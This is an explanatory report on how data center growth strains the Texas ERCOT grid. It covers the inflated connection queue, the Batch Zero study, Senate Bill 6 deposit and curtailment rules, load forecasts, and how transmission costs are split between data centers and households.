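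In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found evidence that this benefit can occur. States where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. But those years are a weak guide to future prices because much of the growth used existing equipment. Dominion now plans to add more gas capacity than it already owns in Virginia, in a region where PJM can't buy enough capacity at its maximum price.

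In the third row of the table, the household increase would disappear if a separate rate made data centers pay the full $1.6 billion, and households would save money if it charged data centers more than that. The data centers would have to keep paying until the equipment's costs were recovered, even if they used less power than planned. GS-5 moves Virginia closer to this arrangement, but its contracts last 14 years and its generation minimum is only 60%.

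Even a perfect rate class would not stop data centers from raising the market price of the power and capacity that Dominion buys for its other customers. If data centers brought their own generation, as PJM's market monitor has proposed, Dominion's other customers would benefit from sharing existing fixed costs with them without competing with them for scarce supply.

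## Requests for grid connection in Texas

Developers have asked to connect almost 500 GW of large loads to the ERCOT grid, about 90% of it for data centers. These requests total more than five times the grid's record peak load, while Dominion's 70 GW of data center requests total less than three times the peak in its area. The large sites already operating in ERCOT have drawn only about 6 GW.

### How one data center becomes several requests

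A developer in Texas applies to the company that owns the local power lines, such as Oncor around Dallas or CenterPoint around Houston, rather than to ERCOT. The line company studies whether the network can carry the load, and ERCOT reviews the study. Every quarter, ERCOT also assesses how stable the grid would be with new power plants and large loads. A site must be included in one of these assessments before it can draw power, as ERCOT (2026) explained to the Public Utility Commission of Texas in August. The last step is ERCOT's approval to energize the site. These rules apply to sites of 75 MW or more.

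Suppose a technology company wants one 500 MW data center and is considering sites near Dallas, Houston and Corpus Christi. Three different companies own the lines there, so it files three requests, and the queue grows by 1,500 MW. It will drop two requests once it picks a site, but picking one can take years. The Belfer Center calls the extra requests "phantom" requests and attributes them to scarce sites and a first-come, first-served system that was easy to enter.

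ERCOT can't simply delete the duplicates, because the three requests may come from three developers competing for the same customer. To help reveal duplicates, Texas Senate Bill 6 requires developers to disclose similar requests.

### The size of the queue

ERCOT's queue of large-load requests held 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By March 26, 2026, it had reached 410 GW, an increase of 178 GW in less than three months, according to ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026). Developers filed 198 requests in that quarter, compared with 225 in all of 2025. ERCOT was about to change its rules, and some developers were probably rushing to file before it did.

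Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives a split by stage from ERCOT's April report:

| Stage | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines the 5.9 GW as the sum of each site's highest draw, even if the sites peaked on different days. The actual load at any one moment was therefore probably lower. The other rows in the table show what developers have requested rather than measured demand.

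The latest count of connection requests is from July 28. The categories in *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), which ERCOT's chief executive presented to state legislators, add up to 498 GW. Press accounts, including *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026), use the slightly lower figure of 474 GW that Governor Abbott gave a few days later.

ERCOT's peak load reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, according to *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). Many articles still compare the queue of connection requests with the previous record, 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. The new record is plausible, since *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that weekly average peaks stayed above a 2023 record for six weeks from late July.

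Oncor's queue is even larger relative to its peak demand. At the end of September it held 293 GW of data center requests and 19 GW of other large loads, while the company's record peak is 33.3 GW. James Burke, Vistra's chief executive, blames speculation by developers for overstated queues, especially in ERCOT (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra owns power plants in Texas and would gain from high demand, so he has little obvious reason to downplay the queue.

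### Batch Zero

Until 2026, ERCOT and the line companies studied requests one at a time. Suppose the lines into an area can carry another 600 MW, and three developers each ask for 400 MW. Each project fits if engineers study it alone, but together the three need twice the additional power the lines can carry. Once one project goes ahead, engineers have to redo the studies for the other two. Texas RE, the organization that oversees reliability in the ERCOT region, describes this method in *Large Load Development* as inadequate for both grid planners and developers, given the number of requests.

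Batch Zero is a single study of all qualifying projects. The Texas commission approved it on June 18, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 11. ERCOT calls it the first such process any grid operator has used for large loads.

#### Who qualifies

ERCOT sorts projects into three groups. "Base load" projects are the most advanced and keep the full amount of power that earlier studies gave them. "Studied load" projects have an earlier study too, but ERCOT still has to work out how much of their request the grid can serve. Everyone else waits for a later batch. The July count looked like this:

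| Preliminary status | Projects | GW | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 430 MW |
| Eligible, group not yet decided | 49 | 25 | 510 MW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 900 MW |
| Excluded, no computer model submitted | 47 | 20 | 430 MW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 870 MW |

The average base load project is about half the size of the average project in either the studied group or the group without a qualifying study. This fits BNEF's national finding that developers are now proposing projects far larger than any they have built.

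Base load includes sites that already operate. According to Nexithon Technologies, ERCOT provisionally accepted 24 GW as base load in Oncor's territory, of which 10 GW was already energized. The 10 GW is more than ERCOT measured across its whole grid in April, so that figure probably refers to approved capacity rather than actual use.

The requirements for projects that have not opened depend on how far each project got under the old rules. A developer may have to show that it controls the site, has ordered equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, has signed construction contracts, and has a customer for the power. It may also have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to the energy data firm Enverus, or $25 million for a 500 MW data center. Dominion's new rate class would require $750 million for a data center of that size, before any reduction for good credit, but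 that collateral covers a 14-year contract.

As part of the technical requirements, each developer has to supply a model of how its equipment behaves on the grid. Of the first 290 models that ERCOT reviewed, only about 18% were acceptable. Developers have 24 days to fix a faulty model, and ERCOT can remove developers that miss this deadline.

#### How ERCOT divides the capacity

ERCOT first accounts for base load, then calculates how much more the grid can reliably carry in each year from 2028 to 2032 and gives each studied project a yearly allocation. It also identifies the new lines needed to serve more load. In an example from Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid*, a developer that asks for 500 MW by 2028 might get 100 MW at first and the rest after the line company upgrades its network.

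Each developer then has to make a financial commitment by a deadline. If it does, ERCOT reserves the capacity for it in later studies, according to Lloyd Gosselink's *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*. This should remove much of the need for repeated studies, because later requests can no longer change what ERCOT has already reserved. However, a project with 100 MW reserved keeps that capacity from others, even if the developer is slow to build.

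Developers can also ask ERCOT to study a site as a controllable load, which means they agree to reduce the site's power use when ERCOT instructs them to. In principle, this could let more data centers share the same lines, since the lines are full for only part of the year. ERCOT's software for this won't be ready until at least 2027.

#### The audit and the timetable

Abbott's audit order interrupted the process four days before ERCOT was due to classify the projects. ERCOT issued provisional classifications on September 3 instead and began checking developers' documents. As of early December 2026, these are the main dates:

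| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2026 | ERCOT plans to file the results of its checks |
| December 17, 2026 | The Texas commission meets |
| February 2027 | ERCOT's board considers rules for the next batch |
| April 9, 2027 | Batch Zero study results are due |
| June 2027 | The next batch begins |
| Fall 2027 | ERCOT completes the Batch Zero transmission plan |

The April date could slip. ERCOT did not ask to change it in August, but told the commission it did not yet know how the audit would affect the study. About 300 projects are going through the checks, 90% of them data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

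ERCOT also stopped letting new large data centers and crypto mines start drawing power from the grid until it finishes. Seventeen sites had completed every other step and expected approval before the end of 2026. They plan to reach a combined peak of 6.6 GW within five years, more than all the operating large loads had drawn by April.

BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost their developers up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The loss is easy to see at the 17 sites, where finished buildings may be standing idle. But most of the 49.8 GW must be further from opening, so a pause of four or five months should cost its developers much less, unless it also delays the study.

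The pause doesn't cover sites between 25 and 75 MW, which connect through their line companies without going through Batch Zero. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 data centers and crypto mines of this size, totaling about 8.8 GW. A developer with a project just above 75 MW now has a good reason to shrink it.

In November, BloombergNEF found no evidence yet that Batch Zero had had a positive effect. Such evidence was unlikely because ERCOT has not allocated capacity to any of the studied projects. Even if the study finishes on time, the first allocations are for 2028, so it will take years to learn whether data centers connect faster.

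### What happened to the queue in Ohio

BNEF has more confidence in financial commitments than in requirements that projects be well advanced. Its best example is the Ohio Power tariff, which cut that utility's pipeline from more than 30 GW to 13 GW by making it expensive to stay in line.

The same cut would reduce ERCOT's 498 GW to about 216 GW. That is close to the roughly 205 GW that ERCOT had found eligible for Batch Zero by late July, but still more than twice the record peak. This is probably both because the Texas queue contains a higher proportion of speculative projects than Ohio's did and because developers in Texas want to build more than the grid can serve for many years.

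One utility's figures suggest that financial requirements alone may not shrink the Texas queue to a manageable size. AEP Texas, which has the same parent company as Ohio Power, reported 41 GW of contracted load through 2030, 88% of it from data centers and crypto mines. For its load to be counted, a customer has to prove that it can pay, fund construction up front and control its site. Yet the total for just one of the state's power line companies is almost half of ERCOT's record peak demand. AEP says the timing depends on the availability of resources, so even contracted load may arrive late.

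Other estimates are far lower. Enverus expected Batch Zero to include 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW, based on its own list of 197 projects. In the Base case by Rosenberg and colleagues, ERCOT has 48 GW of data centers in 2035, including existing ones. That would be about a tenth of the current queue.

### From requests to a load forecast

ERCOT needs a forecast of peak load to plan new lines and to judge whether Texas will have enough power plants. In April, ERCOT (2026) released a preliminary forecast in which peak load reaches 278 GW in 2029 and about 368 GW in 2032, four times the current record. ERCOT built the forecast from data supplied by the power line companies, as state rules require, and immediately said that it considered the result too high.

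The line companies' forecast was about 21 GW too high for its first summer. It put the 2026 peak at about 112 GW, while ERCOT's own estimate was 90.5 to 98 GW, according to Utility Dive. The actual peak was a record 91.1 GW, near the bottom of ERCOT's range. Cooler weather can explain a few gigawatts of the gap, but not most of it.

#### Two ways to discount the claims

In 2025, ERCOT reduced the transmission companies' demand forecasts based on how earlier claims had turned out. S&P Global reported that ERCOT applied separate adjustments to data centers and to projects supported only by a letter from a company officer, and delayed projected start dates by 180 days. The adjusted forecast added 60 GW of demand by 2031, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025).

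The April 2026 forecast rises by about 30 GW a year between 2029 and 2032, so a half-year delay alone would lower the figure for any given year in that period by roughly 15 GW.

ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the commission two options. The first was to use a realization rate, the share of promised load that actually appears. ERCOT would have calculated it from data centers and similar sites that were expected to energize by March 1, 2026. The second was to use the results of Batch Zero. ERCOT recommended the second option, and in June the commission told it to use the base load figure.

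The adjusted forecast was due in mid-August, but ERCOT now wants to verify the base load projects first, so the official discount is still unknown.

#### A worked example

The published figures are enough to show how much depends on the discount. The calculation is:

peak load = other demand + realization rate × claimed new large load

ERCOT's *Long-term Load Forecast* (2025) projects that ordinary demand will grow by 1.1% to 1.3% a year. At 1.2%, the 2026 record of 91.1 GW would grow to about 98 GW by 2032. The remaining 270 GW of the 368 GW forecast is therefore roughly the demand that the power line companies expect from new large loads.

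| Realization rate | New large load | Peak in 2032 | Multiple of 2026 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 270 GW | 368 GW | 4.0 |
| 50% | 135 GW | 233 GW | 2.6 |
| 43% (as in Ohio) | 116 GW | 214 GW | 2.3 |
| 25% | 68 GW | 166 GW | 1.8 |
| 10% | 27 GW | 125 GW | 1.4 |

Each change of ten percentage points moves the forecast by 27 GW, nearly 30% of the current record peak. No plausible change in population or weather would have a comparable effect.

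The commission's method would put Texas near the 25% row. Adding the 65 GW of base load to 98 GW of other demand gives 163 GW, and including the 25 GW that ERCOT had not yet assigned to a group raises the total to 188 GW. Both totals are a little too high because some of the base load is already operating and counted in the 2026 peak.

This method is a reasonable test of whether projects are real, but not of how much power they will use. If the base load projects peaked at 40% to 50% of their approved connections, like the older sites that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, 65 GW of connections would add 26 to 33 GW. The 2032 peak would then be about 124 to 131 GW, close to the 10% row. New AI data centers may use a larger share of their approved connections than the older sites did.

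The base load figure could also be too low. It leaves out the 114 GW of studied load, some of which will get allocations from 2028 onward, and any project that enters a later batch and opens before 2032.

### Reserves, solar power, batteries and gas

Texas has no up-to-date official outlook for its reserves. ERCOT normally publishes one twice a year, but the commission let it skip the May 2026 edition because the load forecast wasn't ready. The December edition could also be late if the audit delays the load forecast.

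In its outlook for July 2026, ERCOT estimated a less than 1% risk of having to declare an emergency between 8 and 9 p.m. (ERCOT (2026)). BNEF's warning about thin reserves applies to the years after 2028, when many more data centers could be running.

Evenings are difficult for the grid because solar output falls before demand does. In May 2026, solar output peaked at 34.5 GW, a record for that month. This was equal to 44% of the month's peak demand, though the two peaks may not have occurred at the same hour. By 9 p.m., solar output is close to zero. Batteries, which charge on cheap afternoon power, discharged at up to 10.2 GW that month.

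Data centers make this harder because they draw about as much power at night as at noon. Suppose Texas adds 10 GW of data centers and 10 GW of batteries that can run at full power for two hours. Such batteries work well for a short evening peak, but they could supply the data centers only from 8 to 10 p.m., for example. Wind, gas or much larger batteries would have to supply the data centers until morning.

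Power plant developers have their own queue, which held 432 GW in late 2025, including 176 GW of batteries, 158 GW of solar and 48 GW of gas, according to Blockspace's *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*. The amount of gas in the queue had grown from 26 GW in October 2024. Even if developers built all 48 GW, it would be less than the 65 GW of base load in Batch Zero, though it might be enough if data centers continue to use less than half of their connection capacity.

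Much of the generation queue is also speculative. Nationally, developers built 13% of the capacity that entered such queues between 2000 and 2020, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figure that Nexithon Technologies cites. At that rate, developers would build about 56 GW of the 432 GW in the Texas queue. For comparison, Texas added about 23 GW between 2024 and 2025.

New gas plants have been especially slow to appear. Texas set up a $9 billion fund to encourage them, but developers have withdrawn about 35% of the proposed projects, partly because of turbine shortages, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. The uncertain load forecast probably also discourages investors, who could lose a lot of money if they built plants for a 166 GW peak and the peak turned out to be 125 GW.

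ERCOT is also adding a new kind of reserve, which the commission approved in July 2026. It will pay plants to be ready to run when called on, in case demand is higher than expected or wind and solar fall short. This should reduce the risk of power shortages in the evening, but it mostly helps ERCOT use existing plants. It will add new ones only if the payments are large enough to attract investors.

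### On-site gas plants

Some developers have bypassed the queue for grid connection by planning their own generation. Enverus counts 23 large projects of this kind in Texas, about 12 GW in total. BNEF's national total for announced on-site gas generation is about ten times as large.

A data center with its own power plant may still want a grid connection. If a site uses 500 MW and its plant fails on a hot evening, the grid suddenly has to supply up to 500 MW more than usual. The Belfer Center points out that a utility has to maintain standby capacity for such sites even if they rarely use it, and that it is unclear who pays for it.

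In this case, Batch Zero lets the developer register the data center and its generators together as a network that may take only a limited amount of power from the grid. The form is on ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page. If the limit for the 500 MW site were 100 MW, ERCOT would only have to provide grid capacity for 100 MW. The data center would have to shut down some of its computers or run spare generators whenever its own plant produced less than 400 MW.

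On-site plants face many of the same obstacles as other gas plants. BNEF is concerned about whether developers in West Texas can build what they have announced. The region has plenty of gas from the Permian Basin, but developers must compete for turbines with utilities and other data center companies planning on-site plants. If the turbines arrive late, some developers will probably apply for a full grid connection, and their projects will return to ERCOT's queue.

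## Texas Senate Bill 6 and who pays for new power lines

Senate Bill 6, which Texas legislators passed in May 2025, is the basis for many of the state's current requirements for large data centers. It requires developers to commit money before they connect, lets ERCOT reduce data centers' power use in emergencies, and orders the Public Utility Commission of Texas to review how customers pay for high-voltage lines. The law leaves most dollar amounts to the commission, so the main disputes came later, over the commission's rules.

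The sponsors were responding to the same growth that has filled ERCOT's connection queue. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites an ERCOT estimate that load would grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, on a grid whose peak was then 86 GW. The final bill passed 31–0 in the Senate and 103–25 in the House. It directs the commission to pursue two aims that conflict whenever a fee has to be set: supporting business development and limiting "stranded" costs, which are what customers keep paying for lines that are no longer needed.

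### What the law requires, and of whom

The provisions of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* cover different groups of customers, but all of them apply only within ERCOT.

| Provision | Loads it covers | Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee, site control, financial commitment, disclosure of similar requests | New or expanded sites with a total load above 75 MW | Adopted September 18, 2026 |
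| Orders to run backup generators or cut load | The same sites, if their backup can serve at least half of their demand and can't export power | Part of the same standards |
| Cuts during forced outages | Customers connected directly to high-voltage lines after December 31, 2025, with exceptions for critical industry and gas facilities | Utilities write the procedures |
| Paid cuts with a day's notice | Customers with a demand of at least 75 MW | In preparation in October 2025 |
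| Review of data centers that share a site with an existing power plant | New loads above 75 MW | Adopted by April 2026 |
| Review of transmission charges | All customers | Proposed in July 2026 |

The 75 MW threshold applies to the whole site, so a 60 MW data center that wants another 20 MW is covered. The commission can lower the threshold but not raise it. City-owned utilities and cooperatives may add their own requirements.

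The disclosure rule only requires a developer to tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that would lead it to change, delay or withdraw the current one. The developer doesn't have to disclose sites it is considering in other states. If three developers are competing for the same tenant, each with one site, all three can truthfully answer no.

### Fees and deposits

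The law sets a minimum study fee of $100,000 and requires developers to show that they own, lease or otherwise control the site. They must also make a financial commitment toward the lines they need, and the commission sets the amount. They can do this by paying a deposit per megawatt, paying for construction, or paying for equipment in advance.

Developers and regulators first proposed very different deposits. Schaper Energy Consulting, whose clients had more than 9 GW of projects in ERCOT, suggested $3,000 per megawatt, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The commission's March 2026 draft proposed $50,000 per megawatt, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections* (2026). For 9 GW of projects, deposits would total $27 million at the lower rate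 and $450 million at the higher one.

The March draft lowered the fees proposed earlier and gave developers more ways to show that a site was ready, according to E&E News' *Texas floats plan to ease data center approvals*. But it still included a separate, nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt.

In June, Governor Abbott told the commission to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. The commission nevertheless softened the rule again before adopting it (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). It dropped the nonrefundable fee and extended the deadlines for starting to use power. Under the final rule, a customer can fall 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT (Novaknown, 2026, *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid*). The utility then deducts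 any unpaid bills from the deposit and returns the rest. Under the March draft, a customer would have lost 80% of that remainder once it was six months late (Greenberg Traurig, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*).

Suppose a developer reserves 500 MW, posts a $25 million deposit, runs up $5 million in unpaid utility bills and never opens:

| | March draft | September rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delay allowed | 6 months | 24 months |
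| Nonrefundable fee | $25 million | None |
| Unpaid bills taken from the deposit | $5 million | $5 million |
| Forfeited from the remaining $20 million | $16 million | None |
| Total cost to the developer | $46 million | $5 million |

(The table leaves out the study fee. The September total would be the same for any deposit large enough to cover the bills.)

Under the September rule, the main cost of holding a place without using it is the interest on the deposit. At 8% a year, that's about $4 million over two years for 500 MW. The nonrefundable fee would also have hit projects that do get built, as the developers rightly argued, but a data center of that size costs billions, so $25 million would rarely have stopped a serious one. Ohio's experience suggests that speculative projects drop out when waiting is expensive, and the commission gave up much of that expense.

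A fee of $50,000 per megawatt would also have raised $3.25 billion from the 65 GW of advanced projects in Batch Zero. The commission's July proposal on transmission charges would use connection fees and forfeited deposits to reduce what other customers pay for power lines.

### Curtailment in emergencies

Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT three ways to reduce data centers' demand, at different stages of an emergency.

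The mildest is a paid service in which ERCOT is to buy demand cuts from large customers through competitive offers, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut back when power is expensive can't take part. This probably rules out many crypto mines, which is reasonable because ERCOT would be paying them for something they do anyway. Most of the remaining customers find it hard to shut down, so the service may attract few offers.

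As an emergency gets worse, ERCOT can order large sites with substantial backup to run their generators or cut load. It must first use all its available market services except the fast reserves that keep the grid's frequency stable. The order doesn't exempt a site from pollution limits, so a data center whose diesel generators have used up their permitted hours would have to shut down computers instead.

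The last resort is load shedding, when utilities disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Utilities must now have procedures, and any necessary equipment, to include newly connected high-voltage customers in these cuts. The law sets no minimum size for this requirement, so a 30 MW data center could be covered if it connects directly to a high-voltage line, even though it falls below the threshold for the deposit.

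Cutting power to several gigawatts of data centers would normally lower the market price when power was scarcest. To avoid that, ERCOT has to account for the paid cuts and the backup-generator orders when it adjusts prices. Power plants then still earn scarcity prices, which matters in a market without capacity payments. PJM's plan to curtail new data centers had a similar purpose, but federal regulators rejected most of it.

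### Data centers next to existing power plants

A data center can get power sooner by locating next to an operating power plant. But if a 1,000 MW gas plant supplies a 400 MW data center next door, only 600 MW is left for everyone else. These deals usually rely on net metering, which measures the plant and the data center together, so the data center may also avoid part of its transmission charges.

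The law requires a review of any such arrangement between a new large load and a plant that was registered as a stand-alone generator on September 1, 2025. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effects, and the commission then has 60 days to approve the deal, reject it or attach conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the deal goes ahead. Plants that the data center's parent company already owned at the start of 2025 are exempt.

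One mandatory condition is that when ERCOT expects an emergency, a plant that can run on demand must still make as much capacity available to the grid as it did before. In the example, the data center would have to stop using the plant's 400 MW, at least until the danger passed. ERCOT also planned to recommend that these data centers cut their load before other customers, according to slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025).

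The Texas Register's *Adopted Rules* (2026), dated April 10, contains the commission's rule for these reviews. Utilities, power plant owners and the Data Center Coalition commented on it. Consumer groups could also comment on the rule, but they cannot join the individual cases, which the law limits to the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and the companies making the deal.

A July 2026 order may become a model for later approvals. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reports that the commission approved the project on condition that the data center cut its load quickly in grid emergencies. The order also limits the data center's participation in programs that pay customers to use less power, which avoids paying it for cuts it is already required to make.

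An earlier text of the bill from the Texas Legislature would have set a minimum transmission charge for customers served by a plant on their own side of the meter. The charge was based on a percentage of their highest draw from the utility. Legislators removed this charge and instead told the commission to study the question as part of a wider review of transmission charges.

### Paying for lines by four summer peaks

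Texas pays for its high-voltage network from a common pool. Whichever company builds a line, its cost goes into a rate that every local delivery company in ERCOT pays, including the city-owned utilities in Austin and San Antonio. The calculation has been:

rate = annual cost of transmission ÷ average load at the four summer peaks

The four peaks are the moments of highest demand on the ERCOT grid in each month from June through September. A delivery company pays the rate multiplied by its customers' average demand at those moments. Large customers generally pay based on their demand at the same four peaks, while households pay by the kilowatt-hour.

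Suppose a small grid spends $70 million a year on transmission. One customer draws a steady 100 MW, and the others draw 900 MW at the peaks. The large customer then learns to predict the peaks and cuts to 10 MW each time:

| | No cut | Cut to 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Load at the four peaks | 1,000 MW | 910 MW |
| Rate per MW | $70,000 | $76,923 |
| Large customer pays | $7.0 million | $0.8 million |
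| Everyone else pays | $63.0 million | $69.2 million |

The large customer pays as if it used 10 MW, although it uses 100 MW for nearly the whole year. The lines cost the same as before, so other customers pay the $6.2 million it avoids, and their charges rise by about 10%.

Nobody knows in advance which afternoon will set the monthly peak, so the customer has to cut its power use on every likely one. If that means two hours on 30 afternoons, it gives up 5,400 megawatt-hours and saves about $1,150 per megawatt-hour. Few customers, and certainly no crypto mines, earn that much from a megawatt-hour of computing, though an AI data center might.

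One such customer has almost no effect on anyone else in a grid as large as ERCOT. But if 10 GW of customers did the same on a grid with a 90 GW peak, the rate would rise by 11%.

The method arose because engineers have to build a network that can carry the highest load, and a customer that stays off the lines at that moment leaves room for others. Cutting demand at the summer peak also reduces the risk of a shortage. But Texas now builds lines for other reasons too, such as carrying wind and solar power across the state and serving industrial areas that run all night. A data center that switches off for 60 hours a year still needs those lines for the other 8,700 hours.

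The commission's staff opened the review in August 2025, according to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026). Many respondents agreed that the method needed to change, but Lloyd Gosselink's *Now What?* found little consensus on a replacement.

### The July 2026 proposal

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Publication* (2026) would replace the four summer peaks with 12, one for each month. Senate Bill 6 requires final rules by December 31, 2026.

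Twelve peaks are harder to avoid, because a customer would also have to guess when demand will peak in months such as January and April. The change should help households, since air conditioning makes their share of demand largest in summer.

The proposal's minimum charge matters much more for new data centers. Large customers would pay for the peak demand they reserved in their contracts, or for their actual demand if it was higher. The 100 MW customer in the example would pay for 100 MW even if it shut down at all 12 peaks. Billing would start when the utility had the capacity ready, whether or not the data center had opened, and would continue for at least 20 years. Dominion's new rate class in Virginia requires large customers to pay for only 85% of their contracted transmission demand, for 14 years.

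This would be expensive for a site that reserves much more capacity than it uses. At $70,000 per megawatt, a 100 MW contract costs $7 million a year. That is about $13 per megawatt-hour if the site averages 60 MW, but $32 if it averages 25 MW, which is roughly the utilization Rosenberg and colleagues assumed for ERCOT. Developers would have a strong reason to request less capacity, which might shrink the queue more than the September deposit rule.

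The minimum would apply only to customers covered by the new connection standards. Existing crypto mines and factories that don't expand could apparently still lower their bills by cutting demand at the peaks, but there would be 12 peaks instead of four. New data centers would lose that incentive. High energy prices would still give them some reason to use less on hot afternoons, but ERCOT could lose a useful source of flexibility just as it connects the largest loads in its history.

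The commission seemed unsure how strict its plan should be. It asked whether the minimum should decline over the 20 years, whether it should follow actual use more closely, and whether data centers and crypto mines should have a separate rate. It also asked how planners should treat capacity that a customer has reserved but isn't using. If planners count it, Texas may build lines and power plants for empty sites, but if they don't, the grid may be unable to deliver power the customer has paid for.

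#### The wider network

Under the proposal, a data center would pay cash for the lines and substation equipment that connect it to the network, and utilities couldn't add those costs to the common pool. *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't settle who pays when the network beyond the site also needs work. The commission asked for comments on whether the cash payment should also cover the upgrades that ERCOT's batch studies recommend for a particular load.

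A 500 MW data center might need a $50 million substation and $200 million of work on lines further away. It would pay for the substation. The $200 million would go into the common pool, and on a 90 GW grid the data center's direct share would be around half a percent.

The data center could also argue against paying the whole $200 million. At $70,000 per megawatt, it would already contribute $35 million a year to the pool, or $700 million over 20 years, mostly for lines that others use. Whether this is enough depends on how much new construction each data center causes, and nobody can attribute the largest lines to a single customer.

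In his June order, Abbott seems to favor charging data centers for the wider grid work too. Masum notes that the August audit covers public subsidies but not grid costs.

### The 765-kilovolt lines

The largest addition to the pool will be a network of 765-kilovolt lines, which have more than twice the voltage of any earlier line in Texas. Higher voltage lets a line carry much more power with smaller losses. In April 2025, the commission chose 765-kilovolt lines for the Permian Basin, the oil region in West Texas, and ERCOT's board approved the rest of the network that December.

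The estimated cost is now about $33 billion:

| Part of the plan | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 765-kilovolt lines | $17.2 billion |
| Local upgrades in the Permian Basin | $4.7 billion |
| Upgrades that accompany the lines in other regions | $11 billion |

That is only the cost of construction. With financing, shareholders' returns, maintenance and taxes, customers could pay nearly $100 billion over the lines' lifetime.

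A 2023 law, House Bill 5066, called for a plan to serve the Permian region, where oil and gas companies want to run more of their equipment on grid power. That demand, rather than data centers, was the original reason for the Permian lines. In its 2024 planning study, ERCOT expected demand in the region to reach about 26 GW by 2038, with roughly half coming from oil and gas and most of the rest from data centers, crypto mines and other new large sites. The oil and gas demand is more dependable because the companies already operate there. Elsewhere in the state, the case for the new lines depends more on ERCOT's general load forecast, in which data centers account for most of the growth.

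The same 2023 law cut the time for deciding on a line from a year to 180 days, according to Texas Scorecard's *Utility Commissioners Hit Pause on Extra-High-Voltage Line Case*. Oncor divided one Permian line into five segments and filed them several weeks apart. Its attorney said the commission's staff had requested this. This makes the work manageable, but the commission can approve one segment before deciding whether the next is needed.

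That risk became real in August 2026, when administrative law judges, who hear such cases and advise the commission, recommended rejecting two segments known as Bell County and Sand Lake. According to San Saba News' *PUC Approves Dinosaur and Drill Hole 765kV CCN Applications* (2026), the judges found that ERCOT's load forecast was overstated and unsubstantiated and contained material errors. They also found that the eastern end of the route didn't have enough spare power to send west, and that new gas plants in the Permian Basin could reduce or eliminate the need for the line. The commission approved two other 765-kilovolt applications, Dinosaur and Drill Hole.

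Oncor and the Lower Colorado River Authority, which would build the disputed route, call the lines urgently needed, according to Texas Scorecard's *Public Utility Commissioners Deny Request for Hearing on Extra-High-Voltage Routes*. Oncor earns a regulated profit on what it builds, so it has a financial reason to support the lines. But waiting for certainty could leave a region short of lines, because a data center can go up in two or three years and a long line usually takes longer. A region without enough lines has to rely on its local plants.

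### Household bills and data centers that never arrive

Texas households pay for transmission through the regulated delivery charges on their bills, not through the competitive energy price. Delivery companies adjust the transmission charge every March and September, so customers start paying for a new line within months of its cost going into the rate. Many fixed-price plans also let the retailer pass these changes on.

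New load can lower this charge by spreading the network's fixed costs over more demand, depending on how much load arrives and how the commission bills it. This example assumes a current rate of $70,000 per megawatt on 90 GW, or $6.3 billion a year, and new lines that add $3.5 billion a year, a little over a tenth of their construction cost. At the current rate, a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peaks pays about $17.50 a month for transmission. The table shows what it would pay once the new lines and load are added.

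| What happens | New load that pays | Rate per MW | Household pays per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centers arrive | 0 GW | $108,900 | $27.20 |
| 65 GW connects but cuts to a tenth at the peaks | 6.5 GW | $101,600 | $25.40 |
| 65 GW connects and pays for an actual peak draw of 30 GW | 30 GW | $81,700 | $20.40 |
| Break-even | 50 GW | $70,000 | $17.50 |
| 65 GW connects and pays for all it reserved | 65 GW | $63,200 | $15.80 |

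These figures are illustrative and leave out any further lines that 65 GW of data centers would need. The billing method affects the household's bill almost as much as whether the data centers come. With the same lines and the same 65 GW of connections, the household pays nearly $10 a month more if data centers can avoid the peaks than if they pay for all the capacity they reserved.

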